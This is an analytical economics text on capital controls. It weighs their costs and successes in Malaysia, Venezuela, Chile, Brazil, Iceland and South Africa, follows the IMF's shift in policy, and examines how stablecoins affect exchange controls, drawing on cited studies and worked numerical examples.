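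The government could also do favours without controls. Petronas, the state oil company, bought the shipping assets of Mahathir's son in mid-1998, before the controls began. In later rescues, the government took over some of Renong's debts in October 1998 and, in December 2000, bought a businessman's 29% stake in the national airline for about twice the market price. As far as Johnson and Mitton could establish, every company on their list with a primary tie to Anwar ended up under pro-Mahathir management or had an owner who changed sides.

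Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have expected too much. Johnson and Mitton returned to the question with other economists in *Malaysian Capital Controls* (2006), this time using company accounts. Connected companies outperformed others before the crisis but not afterwards. Either the government helped them less than investors had predicted, or the help did not show up in the accounts, for example because an owner had moved the benefit into a private company.

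Kaplan and Rodrik (2002), in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?*, saw no increase in petty corruption and judged that officials ran the controls openly and with "remarkable efficiency". But they took the complaints about cronyism seriously, quoting Jomo's view that powerful business interests had abused the opportunity to get bailouts at public expense and extend their hold on the financial sector. The evidence is consistent with the government rewarding its friends in the months after September 1998. There is much weaker evidence that the capital controls made these rewards possible, and the 1998 share prices probably overstate how large the rewards were.

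### Venezuela's cheap dollars

There was little incentive for petty corruption in Malaysia because, as Kaplan and Rodrik note, no black-market premium for foreign currency appeared. Dollars cost about the same at a bank as on the street, so permission to buy them was hardly worth a bribe.

In Venezuela, permission to buy dollars at the official rate was worth far more than the official price of the dollars. Hugo Chávez's government created a currency commission, CADIVI, in February 2003, after a strike had shut down much of the oil industry. Oil sales brought in most of the country's foreign currency, and CADIVI decided which importers, travellers and students could buy some of it at a fixed rate. From February 2013 that rate was 6.30 bolívares to the dollar, but by the end of the year a dollar sold for about 60 on the black market.

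At those prices, a Venezuelan importer approved to buy $1 million paid 6.3 million bolívares. She could recover all of it by selling $105,000 on the street and, if she imported nothing, keep the other $895,000. Chinese firms that faked trade with Hong Kong to exploit a gap of about 1.5% made $15,000 before costs on the same sum. The Venezuelan gain was about sixty times larger, and no plausible amount of document checking could deter everyone from seeking it.

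Some applicants overstated the price of real imports, and others claimed dollars for goods that never arrived. Venezuelans called the companies that existed only to apply for dollars *empresas de maletín*, or briefcase companies. Ordinary people also travelled abroad to turn the dollar allowance on their credit cards into cash they could resell at home.

The best-known estimate of the loss came from senior government officials in 2013. Jorge Giordani, the planning minister, Edmée Betancourt, who briefly headed the central bank, and others said that fraudulent claims had taken a large part of the roughly $59 billion released in 2012. The figure usually quoted is $20 billion. It is a politicians' estimate, not an audit, made while officials were arguing about who had let the fraud happen. They had little reason to exaggerate their own government's failure, but some had reason to blame a rival's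 department. The government replaced CADIVI with a new agency in 2014 and continued to ration dollars.

The dollars belonged to the state, so the public bore most of the loss. The state sold them cheaply to make food and medicine affordable, and this did lower costs for honest importers. But an importer who bought dollars at 6.30 could price her goods as if she had paid 60, unless price controls prevented it.

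An official who approved a $1 million application handed over a gain of $895,000 that he could not legally share. If he took a bribe of $200,000, both he and the applicant were much better off. Honest applicants then had to compete with people who were willing to pay. In 1974, the economist Anne Krueger called this kind of competition rent seeking. People spend money and effort to win a gain that a rule has created, and the effort produces nothing. The bribe only moves money from one person to another, but the offices, fake paperwork and months of lobbying are a loss to the economy.

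Officials' discretion matters as well as the size of the gap. In Britain's investment currency market, buyers paid an open premium, so officials could not hand out currency at a discount. A government that auctions its permits keeps the gain for the treasury and leaves its officials no favours to sell. It would still have to stop false claims wherever it kept a cheaper rate for favoured purposes.

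### Against what should the costs be set?

A control on outflows is meant to prevent a loss that could be much larger than any of these. As Kaplan and Rodrik summarise the argument, creditors can panic and drain the reserves of a country whose economy is basically sound, because each wants to get out before the others. If the government temporarily stops people converting their money, the rush ends, and it has time to correct its policies.

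Suppose that controls cost the crown country 0.5% of its national income a year in lost trade, favours and more expensive loans, and that a currency crisis would cost it 10%. If the chance of a crisis is 4% a year and controls halve it, they save an average of 0.2% a year, less than they cost. If the chance is 20%, halving it saves 1%, twice the cost. The same controls can therefore be worth having when a run is likely but not in calm years. A government that keeps them permanently pays for them in every calm year, but one that waits for trouble has to build an administration in the middle of a panic.

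The four costs can't be added together because they have been measured in different units. Wei and Zhang give a tariff equivalent, Forbes measures how closely investment follows cash, Johnson and Mitton use share prices, and the Venezuelan officials gave a dollar figure. These measures also mix losses with transfers. When taxpayers rescue a badly run company, its shareholders gain what taxpayers lose, and the country as a whole is poorer mainly because the company goes on wasting resources. When a container waits a month at a port, nobody gains. A total should count transfers separately, since voters may care a great deal about who received them.

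The benefits are just as hard to measure, because they depend on what would have happened without the controls. Kaplan and Rodrik compared Malaysia with South Korea and Thailand, which had borrowed from the IMF instead. The results were mixed and generally less favourable to Malaysia when they tracked all three countries from September 1998. But Malaysia did better on almost every measure, including employment, wages and inflation, when they tracked each country from the date it adopted its own remedy.

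Kaplan and Rodrik defend comparing the three countries from the start of each one's programme because South Korea and Thailand were already recovering by September 1998, while offshore banks were still paying 20–40% interest on ringgit deposits. A sceptic can reply that world conditions differed when each programme began, and that their attempt to correct for this could not remove the differences. Whether the Malaysian controls look better than the IMF's remedy depends largely on the choice of starting date.

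Much of Venezuela's loss came from the government holding the official price of the dollar at 6.30 bolívares while creating money that made the bolívar worth far less. The capital control was only partly responsible for that loss. The government could have removed most of the reward for fraud by letting the official price rise, even with all the paperwork still in place. But it could not have held the price at 6.30 for long without the control.

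Jomo argues in *Capital Controls* that controls are often a means to some other policy, so he asks whether a government is using them for workers, consumers and the public interest or to save the politically well-connected. A calculation of national income alone would miss the difference. Kaplan and Rodrik accept that their calculation leaves out politics, though they observe that the controls made it easier for Mahathir to dismiss and humiliate Anwar. It also stops too early to show whether foreign companies would build fewer factories in Malaysia over the following decades because the government had once locked investors in.

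## Which controls held, and what did they have in common?

A capital control can hold in more than one sense. It can keep prices different on its two sides, change how much money crosses or how long it stays, or achieve what the government wanted, such as a cheaper currency or a quicker recovery. A control may do one of these and fail at the others. Chile's compulsory deposit, for example, changed the kind of money that came in far more clearly than the amount.

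### Chile's deposit, 1991–98

In the early 1990s, Chile's central bank kept interest rates high to bring down inflation. The high rates added to a surge of foreign money, which pushed up the peso and hurt exporters. To keep rates high without attracting even more money, the bank introduced the *encaje*, the interest-free deposit whose cost to smaller firms Forbes measured.

An investor who raises $100 abroad at 5% and puts $30 on deposit has $70 left for Chilean bonds. He loses a year's interest on the deposit, $1.50, which is about 2.1% of the $70. The loss is the same however long the $70 stays, so it works out at about 26% a year if the money leaves after a month and 0.4% a year if it stays for five years.

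*Controls on Capital Inflows* (De Gregorio, Edwards and Valdés, 2000) gives a general formula for the yearly cost, ignoring compounding: roughly i × u/(1 − u) × h/k, where i is the foreign interest rate, u the share deposited, h the months the central bank keeps the deposit and k the months the investment lasts. The foreign interest rate matters as much as the share. The table applies the formula to a 30% deposit held for a year.

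| Length of stay | Yearly cost if the deposit would have earned 5% | Yearly cost if it would have earned 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25.7% | 10.3% |
| 3 months | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 year | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% | 0.2% |

De Gregorio and colleagues found that foreign interest rates, which Chile did not control, caused most of the short-run changes in the cost of the deposit. For a time, investors could also lower this cost by making the deposit in yen instead of dollars. Yen earned much less interest, so investors gave up less by depositing them. They seem to have done this mainly in the second half of 1994, and from January 1995 the central bank accepted only dollars.

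Chile revised its deposit rule many times in what De Gregorio and colleagues call "a war of sorts" between officials and investors. From June 1991, borrowers had to deposit 20% of new foreign loans with the central bank for the length of the loan, with a minimum of three months and a maximum of a year. At a 5% foreign interest rate, this cost 1.25% a year on both three-month and one-year loans, so it did little to single out short-term money. During 1992 the bank raised the share to 30% and fixed the period at a year for all loans. In 1995 it extended the deposit to money entering through depositary receipts, certificates that trade in New York and represent shares held in Chile. Investors could also bring money in as business investment, so in October 1996 officials began approving only productive projects. In December 1996 they exempted loans below $200,000, then halved that limit three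 months later.

Closing loopholes makes the deposit hard to evaluate, because its strength changed even when its official rate did not. De Gregorio and colleagues built an index of that strength, which returned to its maximum each time officials closed a loophole and then declined as investors found the next one. They set the pace of decline by judgement, so the somewhat stronger results they got with the index partly reflect their view of how much each loophole mattered.

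The deposit's clearest effect was on the maturity of Chile's foreign debt. The short-term share fell from 19% in 1990 to 5% in 1997, while it rose in most emerging economies. De Gregorio and colleagues estimate that the deposit reduced short-term inflows by 0.5% to 1% of GDP a quarter, and that longer-term money replaced them, so the total hardly changed. One of their methods suggests that the deposit raised Chilean interest rates by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, but they did not find a significant long-run effect on the gap between Chilean and foreign rates. Their evidence on the exchange rate is mixed. The peso kept rising by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, so the deposit slowed it only a little, if at all.

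Some of the shift in maturity may have happened only on paper, since a lender could avoid most of the cost by calling a loan long-term. De Gregorio and colleagues accept that relabelling is possible. Valdés-Prieto and Soto (1998), in *The Effectiveness of Capital Controls*, found that exempt short-term inflows replaced those subject to the deposit, so total short-term credit to private borrowers was no lower. But *The Chilean-Style of Capital Controls*, another statistical study, judged the deposit successful on monetary policy, maturity and volume despite evasion.

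In 1998, after the Asian crisis, investors were selling pesos instead of buying them, so a charge on bringing dollars in no longer made sense. The central bank cut the deposit to 10% in June and to zero in September.

### Brazil's taxes, 2009–13

Brazil faced Chile's problem after the 2008 financial crisis, when interest rates were close to zero in rich countries but not in Brazil. Guido Mantega, the finance minister, openly wanted to stop the currency, the real, from rising and hurting exporters. Most governments in his position use compulsory deposits because a new tax needs a vote in the legislature, but Brazil already had a general tax on financial transactions that ministers could extend and raise by decree.

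*Capital controls in Brazil* (Chamon and Garcia, 2015) follows the measures day by day. On 19 October 2009, after the market had closed, the government announced a 2% tax on foreigners' purchases of Brazilian shares and bonds. The tax applied from the next business day, so nobody could rush money in ahead of it. A year later the government raised the rate for bonds and similar assets to 4%, and two weeks after that to 6%.

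Investors could avoid the tax on shares by buying a depositary receipt in New York and exchanging it for the shares in Brazil. The government taxed the creation of new receipts at 1.5% in November 2009 and their conversion into shares at 2% at the end of 2010. Receipts for Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, had traded at almost exactly the price of the shares they represented. After the taxes they cost more, at times by nearly 2%, because a foreigner who paid 1.9% extra for a receipt still saved a little by avoiding the tax on shares. When the government dropped that tax in December 2011, the premium shrank towards zero.

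Companies and banks could still borrow abroad, so in March 2011 Brazil's government put a 6% tax on foreign loans of less than a year. Such loans had made up about half of new foreign borrowing, and they almost vanished. In April the government extended the tax to loans of up to two years, and 97% of new borrowing was then for more than two years. The interest rate on dollars inside Brazil, which had been about one percentage point above the world rate before the controls, briefly passed 8% that spring for 90-day dollars. It then fell back as banks borrowed for longer periods, which cost them little because long-term dollars were also cheap.

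Foreigners could also bet on the real with futures contracts, which require only a small deposit, called margin. With $100,000 of margin behind a $1 million contract, a 6% tax on the money brought in costs $6,000, or 0.6% of the bet. In July 2011 the government responded by announcing a 1% tax on the full value of the contract, which would cost $10,000 in this example. The decree also allowed the government to raise the rate later. By the end of September, foreigners had cut their net position in these contracts by about 95% from its July peak.

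Chamon and Garcia found that the measures before the tax on futures had little clear effect on the exchange rate. After that tax took effect in September 2011, the real fell by between 4% and 10% more than other influences could explain, and they prefer the upper figure. They suggest that the tax may have closed the main remaining way round the earlier measures. But the central bank had unexpectedly cut interest rates on 31 August, which also made the real less attractive, and Chamon and Garcia cannot separate the two effects. Other studies they cite found a small effect or none. Van der Laan, Cunha and Lélis (2017), in *On the effectiveness of capital controls during the Great Recession*, studied the flows instead and found that changes in the tax produced abrupt breaks in foreigners' purchases of Brazilian shares and bonds.

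Brazil's revenue from taxing currency exchanged by incoming investors rose from 1.4 billion reais in 2009 to 5.4 billion in 2010, so many investors paid the tax instead of avoiding it. Brazil had used a similar tax in the 1990s, at rates of up to 9%, but Carvalho and Garcia (2006), in *Ineffective Controls on Capital Inflows Under Sophisticated Financial Markets*, estimated that those controls held back inflows for only two to six months. The later taxes may have done better because the government kept extending them. It removed the taxes on bonds and futures in June 2013, when it had begun to worry that the real was too weak.

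### Malaysia's closed border, 1998

Malaysia wanted to stop speculation against the ringgit, most of which took place in Singapore. Speculators there borrowed ringgit, sold them for dollars and hoped to repay the loans after the ringgit had fallen. In September 1998 the government required all sales of ringgit assets to go through authorised Malaysian firms and all ringgit held abroad to be returned to Malaysia, which left none in Singapore to borrow. It did not restrict trade payments or profits from foreign-owned factories.

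In February 1999 the Malaysian government replaced its one-year ban on foreigners taking their investments home with a levy, so investors could leave if they paid. The levy was lower for money that had stayed longer. The government dropped the levy in 2001 and the fixed exchange rate in 2005, but kept the ban on trading ringgit abroad.

Malaysia's controls worked as a barrier. Kaplan and Rodrik cite an IMF report that found only a few attempts at evasion and no sign of false import invoices. Whether the controls helped Malaysia depends on the starting date of the comparison. Malaysia's economic growth was 5.7 percentage points higher than South Korea's when measured from the date each country adopted its own remedy, but 7.5 points lower when measured from September 1998.

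Dornbusch (2002), in *Malaysia's Crisis*, argues that the crisis was already passing when the controls began. The US Federal Reserve cut interest rates by 0.75 percentage points between September and November 1998, which helped every country in the region. Malaysia had also started from a stronger position, since its short-term foreign debts in 1996 were 41% of its reserves, against 193% in South Korea. He says the offshore interest rate on ringgit was around 10% in August, far below its peak, and jumped to 28% on the day the controls began. Kaplan and Rodrik put it at 20% to 40% just before the controls. If Dornbusch is right about August, their case for measuring Malaysia's recovery from September is much weaker.

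They reply that Malaysia's output in the quarter when the controls began was about 11.5% lower than a year earlier, a deeper fall than South Korea ever had, so the recession at least was not over. They also doubt that a country that had just cut itself off from foreign investors could gain much from those investors' improved mood. Dornbusch, for his part, found no evidence that the controls did obvious harm. Both sides can accept that Malaysia restricted capital flows, suffered little evasion and recovered about as well as its neighbours, a better result than most economists predicted at the time.

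### Iceland's long exit, 2008–17

Iceland's three largest banks failed within days of one another in October 2008. Foreigners had put large sums into bonds and deposits in Icelandic krónur to earn high interest, and they now wanted to withdraw their money as the currency collapsed. In November the government, with the IMF's support, barred most capital outflows. Payments for trade remained unrestricted, but exporters had to bring their foreign earnings home.

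Krónur held abroad became cheap because their owners could do little with them. Suppose a euro bought 170 krónur in Iceland and 220 outside. A fish exporter who earned €1 million could sell it abroad and bring home 220 million krónur to pay wages, 50 million more than an Icelandic bank would have paid. The country would have lost €1 million of the foreign currency the controls were meant to collect. In 2009 the authorities required exporters to charge their customers in foreign currency and restricted the use of krónur bought abroad. In 2012 parliament closed another gap, which had let foreigners take repayments on certain bonds out of the country.

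Iceland took longer to lift its controls than to impose them. If the government had simply lifted the controls, foreign holders of krónur would have sold them all at once. The failed banks' creditors, also mostly foreign, would have added to the rush when they received krónur from the banks' remaining Icelandic assets.

From 2011 Iceland's central bank held auctions that matched investors who wanted to take money out of the country with investors willing to bring it in. Suppose an American fund exchanges 2.1 billion krónur for €10 million. An investor who agrees to keep money in Iceland for at least five years supplies the €10 million and receives the 2.1 billion krónur, which is more than the ordinary market would pay. The fund accepts a loss, and the central bank's reserves do not change.

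In 2015 the government threatened the creditors with a 39% tax on the failed banks' assets. They avoided it by handing over enough of their króna assets to remove the danger to the currency. In June 2016 the central bank offered the remaining foreign holders one euro for every 190 krónur, when a euro cost about 140 in the ordinary market. Some large funds refused, even though those who did had to leave their money in accounts that paid almost no interest.

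In March 2017 the government lifted nearly all the controls, and the central bank offered a new price of 137.5 krónur per euro to the funds that had held out. A fund with 1.9 billion krónur would have received €10 million in 2016 and €13.8 million nine months later. Much of the difference came from the króna's rise, but the discount to the market price also shrank, from more than a quarter to about a sixth. An authority that improves its offer to holders who wait gives them a reason to refuse the first offer next time.

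Iceland also borrowed Chile's deposit requirement as it lifted its controls. To stop the same kind of money from returning, the central bank in 2016 began requiring foreigners who bought bonds to leave 40% of the money in an interest-free account for a year. The account was in krónur, so investors gave up Icelandic interest of 5% or more. If it had been in euros, as Chile's was in dollars, the deposit would have cost them almost nothing, because euro interest rates were then around zero.

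Iceland's controls contained the outflow, but how much they contributed to its recovery is harder to establish. A cheap currency also helped exporters, a tourist boom brought in foreign money, and Iceland had an IMF loan. No similar country went through the same collapse without controls.

### South Africa's two rands

South Africa created a separate currency for foreigners' capital, which makes it the nearest precedent for a separate agent currency with rules for exchanging it. After police killed protesters at Sharpeville in 1960, investors pulled money out of the country, and the government blocked foreigners from taking out the proceeds from selling South African assets. In 1979 it replaced the block with the separate currency, called the financial rand. It abolished the financial rand in 1983, brought it back in September 1985, when it stopped repaying foreign debts, and abolished it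 for good in March 1995.

South Africa's commercial rand was used for trade, interest and dividends. A foreigner who sold South African shares received financial rand and could turn them into dollars only by selling them to another foreigner who wanted to invest in South Africa. The government decided which investments qualified, and the foreign buyers and sellers set the price.

Suppose a dollar costs 3 commercial rand or 4 financial rand. A foreigner who sells shares for 1 million rand gets $250,000 at the financial rate, instead of about $333,000 at the commercial rate. Those dollars come from a new investor, who uses the rand to buy shares, so the country's reserves don't change. If sellers outnumber buyers, the financial rand falls until enough buyers appear, and the departing investors bear the loss.

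The arrangement had a cost that the government was slow to eliminate. The new investor paid $250,000 for shares worth 1 million rand. If the shares pay a dividend of 50,000 rand, he can convert it at the commercial rate and take home $16,700, a return of 6.7%, while a South African who owns the same shares earns 5%. The discount therefore subsidized new foreign investors, and the country paid for this in dollars every year.

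The two-rate system also rewarded people for disguising the source of their money. Anyone who could bring dollars in at 4 rand each and take them out at 3 would gain a third on each trip, so officials had to check that money leaving at the commercial rate really came from trade or income. The size of the discount showed how much foreigners wanted to leave. The government abolished the system in 1983 but needed it again within three years. By 1995, after the first democratic election, the discount had narrowed, and ending the system did not cause a collapse.

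### Evidence from many countries

Case studies cannot show whether Chile or Malaysia was typical, but comparing many countries can mislead because governments usually limit inflows when money is pouring in and outflows when it is pouring out. A simple comparison will find more foreign money entering countries with inflow controls, as if the controls had attracted it, and slower growth in countries with outflow controls, because those countries were already in a crisis.

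Researchers' methods for dealing with this each rest on an assumption. De Gregorio and colleagues used earlier values of economic conditions to predict later ones, which works if the past affects inflows only through those conditions. Chamon and Garcia looked at short periods around each announcement, which works if nothing else important happened in those days, but something else important did happen in August 2011.

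The economist Michael Klein (2012) compared walls, his term for lasting controls on many kinds of asset, with gates, which governments open and close on a narrower range of assets. Chamon and Garcia report that he found gates had little effect on the wider economy. Brazil's taxes were gates in his sense, since they left direct investment and other flows untaxed. They had the strongest effect after the government extended them to almost every other route, when they were closest to a wall.

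Countries with lasting controls, or walls, tend to be poorer and have less developed financial markets, so investors there have fewer ways around a rule to begin with. Klein's finding therefore does not mean that a country with gates should build a wall. China has a wall, and its unexplained outflows still came to about $200 billion a year from 2015 to 2017. A country whose banks already trade futures in New York would find a wall much harder to build.

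Nicolas Magud, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reviewed more than thirty studies in 2011 and complained that researchers defined success differently and relied too much on Chile and Malaysia. After putting the results on a common scale, they found the best evidence that inflow controls lengthen maturities and give the central bank more freedom to set interest rates. They found less evidence of an effect on the exchange rate and little of an effect on the total volume of money. Chamon and Garcia summarise the literature similarly and add that part of the change in maturity may be relabelling.

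### What the more successful controls shared

All the more successful governments adjusted their rules quickly. Brazil could change a tax overnight, and Chile's central bank could redefine what the deposit covered. Iceland needed parliament for its largest changes, but its central bank wrote the detailed rules. These governments could also apply their rules through licensed banks and exchanges, which investors had to use and officials already supervised. De Gregorio and colleagues say Chile's deposit worked for so long because the country had long experience of running controls and little corruption. They conclude that such a rule should be as neutral as possible, to limit the scope for corruption.

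Each of them also let useful money through. Malaysia and Iceland left trade payments free, and Malaysia exempted direct investment. Firms could abuse these exemptions by making false declarations, but honest firms had less reason to evade the controls, and governments could keep them in place without stifling exports.

The pressure on these controls also eased. Investors turned against Chile in 1998 and Brazil in 2013, panic in Asia faded within months of Malaysia's controls, and tourism filled Iceland's reserves. None of these governments had to maintain controls against a large and growing spread for long, as Venezuela's did. The controls gave them time, which they mostly used to fix whatever had made people want to move their money.

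Which controls appear to have held depends partly on luck and partly on which cases economists choose to study. De Gregorio and colleagues thought in 2000 that controls could do little for a country that investors were trying to leave, and that they might make a run worse. Malaysia and Iceland are at least partial counterexamples, but both banned outflows outright instead of using a small levy like Chile's. Malaysia did so more than a year after it had stopped supporting the ringgit, and if Dornbusch is right that the crisis was already passing, it is the weaker counterexample.

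### The IMF changes its mind

In 1997 the IMF was preparing to amend its Articles to make free movement of capital one of its goals, but the Asian crisis ended that plan. By 2008 the IMF was supporting controls in Iceland, and in 2012 it adopted a formal policy, its "institutional view". It no longer considered full freedom for capital the right aim for every country at all times. A government could use controls on inflows during a surge if it had little room left to change its interest rates, budget or exchange rate, and it could use controls on outflows in a crisis. Controls were not to replace needed reforms, and they were to end when the pressure did.

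The IMF's 2012 policy did not cover governments that saw danger building up without a surge in inflows. If companies borrow a little more in dollars each year, the total can become ruinous though no single year looks alarming. In 2022 the IMF revised its policy to allow controls on inflows in advance when foreign-currency debt made a country vulnerable. This brought its advice closer to Chile's practice, since Chile's deposit requirement applied in calm months too.

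### Letting people out

Controls on outflows are hardest to manage when they are lifted, because the owners of the trapped money have been waiting to withdraw it. Malaysia let them take it out if they paid a levy, Iceland negotiated with them, and South Africa had let them sell their holdings at a discount throughout.

Argentina took another approach in April 2025. Backed by a new $20 billion IMF loan, the government scrapped the $200 monthly limit on dollars that individuals could buy at the official rate and let the peso move within a band. It also let companies send abroad profits earned from 2025 onwards, but kept restrictions on profits from earlier years. Foreign investors could then bring in money without fearing that it would be held up along with the older profits.

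In September 2025, with an election approaching and demand for dollars rising, the central bank cut back the freedom for individuals. It barred people who bought dollars at the official rate from reselling them through the securities market for 90 days, because buyers had been profiting from the higher price there.

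## What do stablecoins and other crypto-assets do to a controlled border?

Argentina's central bank could stop people from reselling official dollars because banks and licensed brokers handled both the purchase and the resale. A stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a fixed value against a currency, lets people hold and send dollars without those businesses. The token is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and anyone can read. A private company issues it and usually backs it with bank deposits and short-term government debt.

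The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes the stablecoin market in *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), a chapter of its annual report. Stablecoins were worth about $320 billion at the end of May 2026, and 99.4% of those backed by ordinary money follow the US dollar. People use them mainly to trade other crypto-assets (tokens on a blockchain). On a smaller scale, savers in countries with weak currencies hold them in place of dollars.

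### What the bank no longer sees

Suppose a country lets its banks sell dollars only for approved purposes, at ten crowns each. A saver whose bank has refused to sell her dollars buys 1,000 one-dollar stablecoins from another resident for 11,000 crowns. Her bank sees an ordinary payment in crowns between two residents. Nobody has applied for foreign currency, and no goods have crossed the border for customs to inspect. Yet she owns a foreign asset once the stablecoins arrive, even if she never sends them anywhere, because the issuer keeps its reserves abroad.

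The seller may be an exporter whose foreign customer paid him in tokens. The official market then loses $1,000, as it did when the Chinese exporter sold her dollars to an underground broker. If all the country's exporters took a fifth of their $10 billion in monthly revenue in tokens and sold them to savers, the central bank would receive $8 billion a month while importers still needed $10 billion, so its $20 billion reserve would last ten months. The BIS reports evidence that moving money from other currencies into stablecoins weakens those currencies in the ordinary market.

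Tokens do not create dollars, however, so their price rises when more people want to move money out, as the underground brokers' price does. If tokens sell for 11 crowns, a trader could buy them abroad for a dollar each, sell them to savers and make 10% each time, but only if he could change the crowns back into dollars at the official rate of 10. The exchange control stops him, so a lasting premium on tokens shows that the control still blocks that conversion. Hofmann, Mehrotra and Paulick (2026), in *Dollarisation and monetary control*, cite research that found a sizeable premium on tokens in emerging economies.

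Exchanging tokens for local money therefore remains a conversion point. A business that does this on any scale needs a bank account in crowns, and officials can require it to hold a licence, check its customers' identities or close. They can't use these controls on people who both earn and spend in tokens, because those people never need to convert them.

Crypto-assets help households get around capital controls more than they help trading companies. Households with no trade business cannot hide money in false invoices, but they can buy a token if someone will sell them one.

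### Nine crises and the wallets with flags in their names

*Stablecoins Meet the Mundell–Fleming Trilemma* (Azar, Farboodi and Sinha, 2026), a preliminary paper the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in August, tests whether people turn to stablecoins when they have most reason to move money. It covers nine crises in eight countries: Myanmar's coup and the dismissal of Turkey's central bank governor in 2021; sanctions on Russia, Egypt's devaluation and Britain's mini-budget in 2022; devaluations in Nigeria and Argentina in 2023; and two collapses of the Iranian rial in 2025.

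The address of a wallet, the account that holds tokens, does not show where its owner lives. But some owners on the Ethereum blockchain register a readable name, and some of those names contain a national flag or a distinctive script, such as Burmese or Persian. Azar and colleagues searched about three million registrations for these signs and assigned wallets to countries. For Argentina, Egypt and Britain, whose languages are spoken widely elsewhere, they used flags alone. They followed the wallets' transfers of the 19 largest dollar stablecoins for 26 weeks before and 26 weeks after each crisis, and compared wallets from the crisis country with wallets from other countries.

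In the week of the crisis, the crisis country's wallets were 1.8 percentage points more likely to receive stablecoins, after allowing for changes among the other wallets. In an average week, 9.8% of all the wallets received any, so this is a rise of nearly a fifth. The increase did not appear in the two weeks before the crisis or the two weeks after. The crisis country's wallets were also 1.3 points more likely to send stablecoins two weeks after the crisis, but that is the only significant result among ten estimates for sending and could easily be chance.

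The amount received rose by 0.127 on a logarithmic scale, which does not mean 13% more money. Most wallets receive nothing in most weeks, and on this scale a wallet that goes from nothing to $1,000 counts as a rise of 6.9. If an extra 1.8% of wallets received a typical amount, that alone would produce a rise of about 0.136. So more wallets received money, but there is no evidence here that each received more.

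The sample limits what these results can show. It includes only wallets that received stablecoins at least once in the 53 weeks, so, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge, the study measures when users received tokens and cannot show how many people began using them. People who put a flag in a wallet's name are probably unusual. Someone with a Persian name may live in Los Angeles, and someone with a Cyrillic one may be Ukrainian. The data also leave out the Tron blockchain, which carries much of the supply of Tether, the largest stablecoin.

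The receipt of stablecoins also does not show which way capital moved. Tokens sent by a brother in London bring money into Nigeria, while tokens bought from a trader in Lagos may help take it out. Britain, one of the eight countries, abolished its exchange controls in 1979. The evidence supports a link between crises and stablecoin use, but it is not a test of whether stablecoins weakened any country's controls.

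### When a government gives way

Azar and colleagues use a model to relate that link to the controls. The model starts with flight pressure, which is the interest rate abroad minus the rate that suits the home economy, both adjusted for inflation. With no inflation, flight pressure in the crown country is 6% minus 3%, or three percentage points.

Households move first. Each has its own cost of starting to use stablecoins, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and adopts them if the benefit exceeds that cost. The benefit is the same for everyone and rises with flight pressure, θ, so the share of households that adopt is α = α₀ + ρθ, where α₀ is the share that would adopt without any flight pressure and ρ is how strongly adoption responds to it. Azar and colleagues call ρ "programmability" because they expect people to move sooner to tokens that software can handle automatically.

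The government then chooses how much effort, f, to put into enforcement. The controls can hold open an interest gap of f/α, so if twice as many households use stablecoins, the same effort holds open half the gap. Whatever pressure the controls do not absorb has to show up as a higher interest rate at home, a temporary fall in the currency, or some of each. The government dislikes all three outcomes, including the effort, and its dislike grows with the square of each one. It chooses the mixture with the smallest total:

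½ [Ω × (interest rate above target)² + Ψ × (fall in currency)² + f²]

Ω and Ψ measure how much the government cares about its interest rate and its exchange rate. If Δ is the gap between the world rate and the government's target, and K = ΩΨ/(Ω + Ψ), the best effort is f = KΔα/(α² + K) and the remaining pressure is Δα²/(α² + K). The table applies these formulas to the crown country's three-point gap, with an invented K of 0.09.

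| Households using stablecoins | Enforcement effort | Gap the controls hold open | Pressure left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | 2.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 30% | 0.45 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.3 points | 2.7 points |

Enforcement effort rises until adoption reaches the square root of K, which is 30% here, and then falls. Below that threshold, more users mean more pressure, and extra enforcement is still worthwhile. Above it, the government spreads its effort over so many users that adding more achieves little, so it does better to let the interest rate and the currency adjust. If it cares equally about the interest rate and the currency, then at 60% adoption it raises its rate from 3% to 4.2% and lets the crown fall by 1.2%. The remaining pressure grows with adoption throughout, even while the government is increasing its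 effort.

This threshold comes from changing adoption while keeping the interest gap fixed, as would happen if tokens became easier to use. In a crisis the gap widens too, and the same equations then imply that the government always tries harder. Suppose a tenth of households use stablecoins whatever the gap, and each point of the gap brings in another fifteenth. A gap of 3 points gives 30% adoption and an effort of 0.45, while a gap of 7.5 points gives 60% adoption and an effort of 0.90. Despite the doubled effort, controls still hold open only 1.5 points of the gap, and the pressure left over rises from 1.5 points to 6. The model therefore predicts that the government will give up as tokens spread over several years, but that in a panic it will try harder with less success.

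None of this has been estimated from data, and the wallet study does not test the assumption that controls weaken in proportion to adoption. That assumption implies almost perfect controls when adoption is near zero, but China's controls leaked heavily through invoices and brokers before stablecoins mattered. In the model, the government also cannot reduce adoption directly, for instance by closing the businesses that sell tokens, and adoption falls back as soon as the pressure does. But Hofmann and colleagues found that dollar bank deposits, an older refuge from weak currencies, stayed at around half of all deposits four years after countries had escaped very high inflation.

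### Do restrictions reduce token flows?

Hofmann and colleagues at the BIS compared dollar deposits with stablecoins directly. From 2000 to 2019, the median share of foreign-currency deposits was about 5% in countries where residents needed approval to open a foreign-currency account at home, and over 30% in countries where they did not. After adjusting for other differences between countries, the share was 29 percentage points lower in a country that required approval throughout 2000–16.

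Rules on stablecoins show no such effect. In 2022 and 2023, median stablecoin inflows were between 1% and 1.5% of GDP, both in countries that restricted their use between residents and foreigners and in countries that did not. These are gross inflows, and outflows are usually about as large, so they measure how much people use stablecoins and are a poor measure of how much capital a country has lost.

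The comparison is weak, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, because inflows might have been even higher without the restrictions. Governments may also restrict stablecoins because residents already use them heavily. To get closer to cause and effect, they follow 12 Latin American countries quarter by quarter. Limits on accounts reduced foreign-currency deposits, but none of the capital-flow restrictions they tested had a significant effect on stablecoins. Only four of the countries had rules aimed at stablecoins. The estimate is that those rules raised inflows by 0.33% of GDP, but the margin of error includes a fall of 0.4%, which would be large given that typical inflows are about 1%, so the result is unclear rather than zero.

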